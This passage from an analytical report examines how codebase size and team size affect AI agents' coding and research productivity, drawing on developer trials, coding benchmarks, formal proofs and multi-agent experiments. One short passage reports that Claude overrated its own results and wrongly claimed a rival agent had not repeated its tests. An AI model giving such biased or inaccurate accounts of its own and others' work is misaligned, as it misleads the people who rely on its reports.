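AI's advantage is clearest in adding newcomers to a project. Neither the month of training in Brooks's example nor Vyssotsky's limit on yearly staff growth has an obvious equivalent for copies of a model that already has the general skills. Learning a particular codebase is harder to avoid. Reading all of SGLang would take about three million tokens, six times what a model uses in the eight-hour test. But agents can search for the relevant files instead, and reading costs less than writing, so the cost is probably much lower than that comparison suggests. It also doesn't grow with the number of agents.

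Memory and turnover are largely the same problem for agents. Prime Intellect had its agents keep a log so that a fresh agent could take over when the earlier conversation got too long. Such notes can be more complete than those a departing employee leaves, but they help less with things nobody thought to write down, such as why an earlier team avoided an obvious design.

If agents work ten times faster than people and also communicate ten times faster, they finish sooner but lose the same share of their effort to communication. Sharing everything with everyone is also impossible. If each agent wrote a daily report of 500 tokens, reading all the reports in a workforce of 1,000 would take 500,000 tokens, as many as an agent needs for its own day's work. In a workforce of a million, it would take 500 million. Agents therefore need groups, summaries and modules, which have the same drawbacks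 for them as for people.

Incentive problems may ease but won't necessarily disappear. Prime Intellect's staff noticed that Claude, Anthropic's model, tended to overrate its own results and underrate those of OpenAI's agent. At one point it wrongly stated that OpenAI's agent had not repeated its tests. The staff called these observations "mostly vibe", so they are only weak evidence that automated reviewers can be biased.

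Shared errors could be a bigger problem. If two human reviewers each miss 20% of faults independently, only 4% get past both, but if two copies of a model miss the same faults, 20% get through. Using different models, or tests that don't depend on a model's judgement, would reduce the overlap. The share of faults that escapes doesn't rise with the number of agents, but the damage might, because one shared error could spoil thousands of experiments at once.

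### Cheap rewriting and cheap growth

AI could also affect the size of codebases. An agent could reorganise old code as soon as its structure starts to cause trouble, while hurried teams put this work off. The developers of SGLang wrote a smaller version, *Mini-SGLang*, in about 5,000 lines, a sixtieth of the original, and report that it keeps the main techniques that make the full program fast. However, it was meant partly for teaching, and the omitted code presumably includes support that real users need for many models, chips and unusual requests.

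Writing a replacement for all 300,000 lines would take about three million tokens, which is trivial for a company that generates trillions a day. It is harder to confirm that the new program does everything that users of the old one depend on. Sculley and colleagues warned about undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without its developers knowing. An agent that rewrites the program may break those systems without any test failing.

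Making code easier to write also has the opposite effect, since it removes a reason to keep programs short. McKinney's agents wrote unnecessary code and later struggled with it. But at COCOMO II's nominal exponent, a codebase a thousand times as long would take only about twice as much effort per line. The outcome would be much worse if the new code were also highly coupled, and much better if agents spent part of their time simplifying it.

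### Would length limit even an unlimited programmer?

*Coding Intelligence Asymptotics* (2025), a short online essay, argues that if programming skill and time were unlimited, the length of a codebase would still slow changes, but only slightly. If each test rules out half of the remaining code, finding a bug in a program of N lines takes about log₂(N) tests, which is 17 for 100,000 lines and 27 for 100 million. The essay concludes that codebases will become far larger and that compile time might become the limit.

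The number of bugs probably also grows with the length of the program. If it grows in proportion, a program a thousand times as long has a thousand times as many bugs, and each takes 1.6 times as many tests to find. Finding them all then takes 1,600 times as many tests, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of about 1.07, slightly below COCOMO II's nominal value.

But this assumes that a test takes the same amount of work however long the program is. If every test builds and runs the whole program, each one takes a thousand times as much work, and the exponent rises to about 2.07. Good tools avoid most of this by rebuilding and testing only the parts a change could affect. How well that works depends on how tightly the program's parts are coupled, so even an unlimited programmer would need a modular program to keep the exponent near the lower figure. Most of the remaining work would take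 machine time rather than labour.

The argument also covers only bugs that someone has noticed. METR describes a bug in the speedrun where the compiled code silently ignored a setting called window_size. The script was short and public, and skilled people were competing to improve it, yet they missed the bug for months until an AI system found it. A search by halves would have located it quickly if anyone had known it existed.

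Bugs that have been noticed can also be slow to find when each test is a training run. Suppose one of 1,000 successive changes has damaged a model. Finding it by halving the list of suspect changes with each run takes ten runs, which is about a minute of training at the speedrun's latest pace. If the damage shows only in runs that last a week, the same search takes ten weeks. Testing 31 versions at a time would shorten it to two weeks but use about six times as much total computation.

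## Tests of AI agents on large and ageing codebases

An early trial on large, old codebases found that AI systems slowed experienced developers down. For acceleration, the important question is whether AI's advantage shrinks as a codebase grows. Suppose people's effort per line stays constant, and an agent needs a tenth of that effort in a program of 10,000 lines but half of it in a program of 1,000,000 lines. The agent's effort per line then rises fivefold as the program becomes 100 times as long, which gives a scaling exponent of about 1.35. That is higher than the 0.9 to 1.2 that seems reasonable for ordinary human projects.

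### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 open-source developers. On average, their projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The typical developer had worked on their project for five years. One participant, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

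The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

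Becker and colleagues list the size and complexity of the projects among five likely reasons for the slowdown. Developers told them that AI did worse in large codebases and missed things that only an experienced contributor would know. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. But the trial had no small projects for comparison, so the evidence on size is mainly the developers' impressions.

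Another of the five reasons was that the developers knew their projects well. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. AI's failure to help somebody with five years' experience of a codebase is weak evidence about how an agent's own effort grows with the size of the code. The trial is now mainly useful as a baseline for measuring change, because the models it tested are long out of date.

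### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. It reported the results in February 2026.

| Trial and developers | Projects | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025, 16 developers | Large and mature | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | Their existing open-source projects | −18% | −38% to +9% |
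| Late 2025, 47 new developers | More varied, including smaller and newer ones | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In the first trial, a task that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. In the later trial, such a task took the ten returning developers about 82 minutes with AI. Some of the new developers in the later trial worked on smaller and newer projects, so they should have gained more than the returning ten if AI lost much of its advantage on large, old codebases. They seem to have gained less. This is only slight evidence against a strong effect of size, because the two groups differed in other ways and their intervals overlap.

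METR doesn't trust these figures as measures of AI's effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Other developers declined to take part for the same reason, and perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks and people that AI helps most. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

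METR is therefore redesigning the study. Its options include running shorter, more intensive experiments, giving everyone the same fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either with AI throughout or without it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, found speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. There is little reason to trust these self-reports, because the developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. AI probably now speeds up experienced developers on mature projects,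 as METR concluded in a progress report, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

Time per task doesn't measure the effect on later work. A change can complete a task and still make the codebase harder to understand or modify. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often AI-written changes that pass automated tests would also satisfy a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept.

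The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by this 68% baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would get an adjusted score of 50%.

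Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when the maintainers judged their changes than when the automated tests did. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others failed to fix the problem or broke other parts of the code.

The study doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable code, because each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the change after feedback. The human-written solutions changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study is also uninformative about large changes. Later models have surpassed the newest ones it tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had itself improved on Claude Opus 4, mainly in code quality. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is also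 out of date. OpenAI stopped using it because some of its tests were flawed and solutions had leaked into models' training data (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

FrontierCode, a newer benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, addresses the same question directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. A change scores zero if it misses any of the requirements the maintainers set for accepting it. Other criteria, such as readability, affect the scores of changes that pass.

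In one task, the agent must write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, but if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, the first line would end up in a different place from the rest. Ordinary tests would not catch the flaw before then. Many such small flaws could make a codebase hard to change.

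In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best scores, 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 34.3% on the 100 hardest. By October, the best score on version 1.1 was 54.6%. According to Epoch AI, that version also has a main set of 100 tasks but has stricter rules against looking up solutions online, so the 54.6% is only roughly comparable with the 34.3%.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, comes closest to testing the effect of codebase size. Its codebases are 25% larger than those in version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines.

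| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Share of the score lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 20% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 56% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 60% |

All the models did worse on the new version, but the two best lost about a fifth of their scores while the weakest lost more than half. Cognition also added 43% more mandatory requirements, so the drop isn't due to size alone. Still, the pattern suggests that better models can overcome some of the difficulty of larger changes. If so, an agent's scaling exponent would fall as AI improves, and growth models that treat it as fixed would overstate the slowdown.

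Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% also understates how many of its changes maintainers could accept, because a change can meet every mandatory requirement and still lose points for style. Even so, an unsupervised agent that merged all its own work into a shared codebase would probably add many changes that a careful maintainer would have sent back.

Agents do better when the goal is a measurable result. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its creators took the code of 48 published computer science papers and deleted the part that implemented each paper's main contribution. They then gave agents five hours, without internet access, to write a better replacement. Opus 5.5 beat the original code on 28 of the 48 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 22.

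These agents had to fit their code into an existing program, but their code didn't have to meet its maintainers' standards. The same is often true in AI research, because an experiment can show that a method works even if its code is untidy. FrontierCode's standards matter more for the shared infrastructure that thousands of experiments depend on.

### Machine-checked proofs and large migrations

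AI can also make correct code much less work to produce. Tests check a program on particular inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that the program has some property on every input the proof covers. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof. Formal verification used to be so slow that few projects attempted it. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about 435 lines of verified code per person per year.

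*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argued that AI was especially suited to writing machine-checked proofs. If a model writes a faulty proof, the checker rejects it and the model can try again, so a tendency to make things up does little harm. The checker also helps when reviewers would miss the same errors as the author, because it doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

Less than a year later, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such tests. They show that for any input under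 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check.

The Russian news site OpenNET (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, 900 times as much as for seL4. At the seL4 project's rate, writing that much would have taken 18,000 person-years. This figure exaggerates the saving, since AI-written proofs may be much wordier than human ones and these prove less. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, while the library proofs show that a program won't crash, but not that its answers are right. The library proofs also cover only the parts of each library that the tests use, and assume a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor.

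Despite these limits, the project did useful maintenance work. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a security flaw in the widely used library libexpat, and prepared fixes for them. It also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its published standard. This property is closer to the kind proved for seL4.

Such proofs could help with large codebases mainly by strengthening modularity. If a module has a proven guarantee about its behaviour, programmers can change its internals and prove the guarantee again without retesting everything that depends on it. But somebody has to specify what each module should do, and an incomplete specification can leave hidden dependencies.

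Proofs would help less with the errors that matter most in experiments. A NanoGPT speedrun script silently ignored its window_size setting, and a proof would have exposed the error only if someone had thought to specify that the compiled program must use the setting. Researchers can't specify in advance that a new training method will work better than the old one, so they would still need to run the experiment.

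AI may also reduce the work of migrations, which move a whole program to a new language, library or data format. Migrations are among the rare changes that cross every module boundary, and such changes could account for most of the work on very large codebases. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest models helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations" before the models' release in November. This is a company's claim about its own product, and weaker evidence than the proofs, which a computer can check. If it is broadly right, AI is already reducing one of the kinds of work that should grow fastest with the size of a codebase.

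### When maintenance uses up the gain

FrontierCode and METR's studies mostly test agents on codebases that people have maintained well. They don't measure what happens after agents have built on their own code for months. The results could be worse in that case, since McKinney's agents struggled with their own earlier code at around 100,000 lines. AI use may also produce more code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines for each hour of forecast work when they could use AI. If every line takes the same work to maintain, maintaining features written this way would take nearly 50% more work.

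Shore argues in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* that extra maintenance can soon cancel out faster coding. In his model, each month spent writing code leads to ten days of maintenance in the following year and five days in every year after that. A team adopts AI after three years and doubles the amount of code it writes per hour. If the new code takes twice as much work to maintain as the old, the team's output of new features returns to its old level after five months. If the new code takes the same amount of work to maintain, the gain lasts 19 months. The maintenance figures only illustrate what a group of developers might estimate.

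A simpler version makes the reasons easier to see. Ten developers work on a project, five on maintenance and five on new code. One unit is the amount of code that one developer writes in a month without AI, and each unit permanently needs 2% of a developer's time for maintenance. Without AI, the team writes five units in the first month. Maintaining them takes a tenth of one developer's time, which leaves less time for new code, so the team's output of new code falls by about 2% a month. The table compares this with what happens if the team adopts AI, where t is the number of months since adoption.

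| Effect of AI | Units of new code per month | Back to five units a month after | Below the team without AI after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 5 × e^(−0.02t) | – | – |
| Writing twice as fast, new code needs twice the maintenance | 10 × e^(−0.08t) | 9 months | 12 months |
| Writing twice as fast, same maintenance per unit | 10 × e^(−0.04t) | 17 months | 35 months |
| Writing twice as fast, new code needs half the maintenance | 10 × e^(−0.02t) | 35 months | never |
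| Writing and maintenance both twice as fast | 15 × e^(−0.02t) | 55 months | never |

In the third row, the team with AI ends up adding new code more slowly than the team without AI only because it has written more and so has more to maintain. This isn't really a loss, since after 35 months it has written about 188 units since adoption and the other team 125. Both teams are approaching the same limit, the amount of code at which maintenance takes all their time, and the team with AI gets there sooner. If new code needs twice the maintenance, however, the team with AI can add only half as much before it reaches the limit, and the total it has written falls behind the other team's after about 30 months.

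Shore concludes that a team that writes code twice as fast must halve the time it spends maintaining each piece of it. That holds if AI helps only with writing. He acknowledges that AI might also speed up maintenance, and Claude's bug fixes in the library project are an example. In the last row of the table, AI halves the time needed to maintain both old and new code. Half of the maintenance staff can then switch to new code, and the team always writes three times as much as it would without AI.

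The example also keeps the team at ten people. If developers write code twice as fast and each unit needs the same maintenance, adding 0.2 developers' worth of labour each month, or 2.4 a year, would hold output at ten units indefinitely. An automated workforce that doubled every year would add far more labour than it needed for this, unless its code became so tangled that each new unit needed much more maintenance than the last.

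## Teams of AI agents: experiments and large runs

A growing workforce of AI agents can stay ahead of the maintenance its code needs only if the agents can work in parallel without duplicating or undoing one another's work. In small experiments, teams of agents have often done no better than a single agent. Much larger teams have succeeded on mathematical proofs, but proofs are unusually easy to divide and check.

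### Teams and single agents on the same budget

A team usually uses more computation than one agent, so a fair comparison has to give both the same budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing a single agent against four kinds of team with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a final step joined their answers. In centralised teams, a lead agent assigned the work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, every agent could discuss the task with every other. Hybrid teams had a lead agent but also allowed some direct discussion between agents.

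| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

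The changes are relative, so in financial analysis the best kind of team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. That task is easy to divide, since one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps that must be done in order. Teams still divided these steps among agents, and one agent would check an inventory that every agent could already see. Their messages to each other used tokens that a single agent would have used on the task.

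The software result is weak evidence. Kim and colleagues tested each combination of model and team on only 20 issues, which left a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, where the typical fix is short, so a team had little work to divide.

Their most robust finding was that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Teams could still be useful as models improve, because a company would give better models harder tasks, on which a single agent would again fail most of the time. But teams don't always help when a single agent's success rate is low, as the command-line tasks show.

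The attempts also used only 4,800 tokens on average, about a hundredth of what a model uses in the eight-hour research test that Chan and colleagues cite. Four agents sharing 4,800 tokens get 1,200 each, which leaves very little for the task after a few messages. Coordination would probably take a smaller share of a budget a hundred times as large.

Kim and colleagues also found that the number of turns a team takes grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.72. By their formula, each of 1,000 agents would take about 400 turns on a job that one agent finishes in seven. But the formula is based on averages for teams of one to four agents, and in teams that small, structure matters as much as size. With three agents, independent teams took 11 turns and decentralised teams took 26. In a separate test with up to nine agents, a weaker model did best in teams of seven, while centralised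 teams of a stronger model gained little beyond five agents.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied team size more widely, from 1 to 32 agents, but let total computation vary too. Their agents built web applications such as an online shop. Total token use rose as teams grew, so a single agent used the fewest tokens. Wu and colleagues treat about eight agents as the most efficient size because tokens per agent were lowest there, but every team built the same application, so the total is the relevant measure. If one agent uses 100,000 tokens and eight agents use 40,000 each, the team of eight uses fewer per agent but more than three times as many in total. A larger team might still be worth the extra tokens if it finished sooner or built something better, but Wu and colleagues compared team sizes only by token use.

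### Agents that share a codebase

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes larger teams. In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decisions. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, about ten per million. Agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million, about three per million. Most of this advantage probably comes from where the team could look. The independent agents had to stay within each project's core code, and about half of the team's finds lay outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic considered the two methods comparable. The team kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so 45 agents were not too many.

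Writing one program together was much harder. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. As the teams grew, they merged a smaller share of their proposed changes into the shared program, and the share fell steeply for two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In teams of 80, those models proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the newest model, Sonnet 5, merged most of its changes while working on files that other agents had written.

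The penalty for team size therefore depended heavily on the model, as the penalty for larger changes did in FrontierCode. Giving the agents fixed roles, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. All the games were bad, even when the agents merged more changes.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 created a branch with the same name. In another test, agents were free to build anything impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. If a million AI researchers picked their projects this way, most would duplicate others' work. A lead agent could assign different directions, but then the variety of the research would depend on how many good directions the lead can think of.

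Teams of agents are also weak at sharing information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A research team faces this problem whenever one agent's result contradicts what the others believe.

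Anthropic adds that passing on context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it. If explaining a job takes as many tokens as doing it, delegation can save time but not computation.

### A compiler and a browser

Two projects from early 2026 show how large teams of agents can stall and how they can resume progress. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The agents had no leader and did not message each other. An agent claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, and Git stopped a second agent from claiming the same task. This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could work on a different one.

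The project stalled when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one enormous test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini got around this with a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the problem was in the files the agents' compiler had handled. The agents could then work on different files and find different bugs.

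Finding the change that damaged a trained model is a similar problem, except that each test may be a whole training run.

Towards the end, new features and fixes frequently broke working functions. Carlini added stricter automatic tests but could not fix several of the compiler's shortcomings. He thought the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what the model, Opus 4.6, could do. McKinney's agents had run into trouble at a similar size. The agents that wrote the compiler read about 14 tokens for every one they wrote, partly because each of nearly 2,000 sessions began with no memory of the project.

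The company behind the code editor Cursor used many more agents to build a web browser. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first arrangement in which agents of equal rank claimed tasks in a shared file that only one agent could edit at a time. Agents kept the file locked too long or failed to unlock it, and 20 agents got as much done as two or three. By Amdahl's law, this implies that 30% to 47% of the work was sequential, so even an unlimited number of agents could do the work of only about three.

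Cursor then let agents edit the file freely and rejected edits based on an outdated version. This removed the queue, but with nobody in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor next divided the agents into planners, which create tasks and can start further planners for parts of the project, and workers, which each finish one task without talking to other workers. After each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue. With this structure, hundreds of workers could change the same codebase with few conflicts, and they wrote more than a million lines in about a week. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) puts the number of parallel agents in the thousands.

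The severe limit at 20 agents therefore came from how the agents were organized and did not apply to agents in general. More management did not always help. Lin removed an agent whose job was to combine the others' work, because it caused more delays than it prevented.

The token counts for the two projects are less encouraging. Carlini's agents used about 2.1 billion tokens, including the tokens they read, while Lin's used trillions. If the browser took two trillion, ten times as much code required nearly a thousand times as many tokens, a scaling exponent of about 3. This is not a reliable measurement of diseconomies of scale, because the projects used different models and tools, and Lin's total may cover several experiments. Still, it suggests that a team of agents can remain productive while becoming much less efficient.

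### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language, such as Lean, that a proof checker can read. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and Anthropic published the result in September. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and used about six billion output tokens. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote none of the mathematics.

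Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), they also duplicated work. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that a Columbia University group had developed. It keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it follows from. An agent can split a hard statement into easier ones, and other agents can look up which unproved statements are ready to work on. Lean checks each proof that an agent submits.

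Prove2Me stores statements and proofs in separate files, so an agent that uses a theorem can ignore its proof, which may run to thousands of lines. This is a nearly ideal example of information hiding. A false statement or a bad definition can still waste a lot of work, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early.

In the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents show no sign of slowing down as the codebase grew. They had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth and 29,511 by the end. They averaged roughly 2,000 a day in the first half and nearly 4,000 a day in the second. The later theorems may have been easier, and the number of agents may have changed, but if the size of the codebase had slowed the agents sharply, their pace should have fallen.

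*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team, of 1,000 agents, that later formalised the same theorem in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens as the earlier team and wrote a proof a seventh as long, without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct it. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in an ordinary database. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and submitted proofs to a shared version, where a grader checked them.

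Martin's team ran into hardware limits well before it reached 1,000 agents. When 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The team solved this by giving each agent its own virtual machine.

### The implied exponent

If the first team's "dozens" of agents means 50, the November team had 20 times as many and finished 9.2 times as fast, in 28.7 hours instead of about 264. If speed is proportional to the number of agents raised to some power, that power is ln 9.2 / ln 20, or about 0.74. In growth models, this is the parallel exponent, λ, which measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to adding researchers who work in parallel. With an exponent of 0.74, a thousand times as many agents would work about 170 times as fast. The exponent would be 0.60 if the first team had 25 agents and 0.96 if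 it had 100.

Even with 50 agents, the exponent depends almost entirely on how one measures the workforce and its output.

| Measure of the workforce | Measure of output | Growth in workforce | Growth in output per hour | Exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | Finished proofs | 20 times | 9.2 times | 0.74 |
| Agents | Lines of Lean | 20 times | 1.3 times | 0.09 |
| Tokens written per hour | Finished proofs | 3.1 times | 9.2 times | 2.0 |
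| Tokens written per hour | Lines of Lean | 3.1 times | 1.3 times | 0.24 |

Finished proofs are the better measure of output, since a shorter proof of the same theorem is no worse. The exponent of 2.0 is more likely to have arisen because the job had become easier than because adding agents makes each one more productive.

The November agents ran a newer model and also benefited from the first proof. Martin's team gave them 60 statements to prove as milestones, the definitions those statements needed, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The agents in the first run had to work out much of this themselves. Working without Prove2Me may have slowed the November agents, but probably not by enough to cancel these advantages.

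The comparison can be roughly corrected for the second run needing only a third as many tokens. At the original rate, 50 agents would have taken about 88 hours to write that many. The second run took 28.7 hours, a speedup of 3.1, and if the 20-fold larger team was responsible for all of it, the exponent is about 0.37. This correction has its own problems, because each agent in the larger team wrote only about a sixth as many tokens per hour. The agents may have spent much of their time waiting for work or for Lean, or the model may have run more slowly. A proper estimate would require running the same model with the same tools and starting material at several team sizes.

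### The classification of finite simple groups

In October 2026, Axiom Math formalised a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which identifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the project produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

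Axiom gave the agents an initial plan, which *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) presents as an interactive map. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the work was split into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, and that the agents found 34 major logical gaps in the published proof. One was a false claim in a 1986 argument, which Axiom repaired by proving a new theorem with two mathematicians who had worked on the classification. The repair reached the same result by another route, so the parts of the proof that relied on that result could presumably stay unchanged.

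The classification took 3.3 times as many lines as the first Fermat proof and 2.2 times as many days. If the two teams were equally large and capable, the scaling exponent was about 0.65, an economy of scale. They probably weren't, since "dozens" is vague and the companies used different systems. Still, with an exponent of 1.5, a team like Anthropic's would have needed about 66 days for the classification. The two projects are hard to reconcile with a steep diseconomy of scale in this kind of work, even at tens of millions of lines.

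### Navier–Stokes

The Fermat and classification runs started from proofs people had already written. Kevin Buzzard, who has a grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat run. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is closer to research because nobody had published a solution. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. They finished 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

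OpenAI divided the agents into groups that could communicate internally. It gave the groups different versions of the problem, assigning some to find a proof and others a disproof, and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later, it used its coding tool Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and passed them to other groups. These steps address the tendency of identical agents to pursue the same idea.

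The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. On average, each agent sent 270 messages, or about three an hour, and wrote 48,000 tokens in total for every message it sent. If a message averaged 500 tokens, messages made up only about 1% of the output. At that length, an agent that read every message would have read 1.35 billion tokens, about a hundred times as many as it wrote. The agents must have read only a small share of the messages, which is how a team of this size avoids the overhead of everyone communicating with everyone.

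Part of the work was sequential. Roughly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. The full team therefore probably worked on Navier–Stokes for less than 40 of the 88 hours. Starting with 10,000 agents might not have saved much time if they needed the Euler result first.

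The run can't be used to estimate the parallel exponent, because OpenAI did not try the same problem with a smaller team and also upgraded the model partway through. Credit for the solution is also disputed. Scientific American reports that it used a method similar to one in then-unpublished work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. If an outside idea did help, the run is weaker evidence of how well 10,000 agents can find one themselves.

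### Published successes and automatic checking

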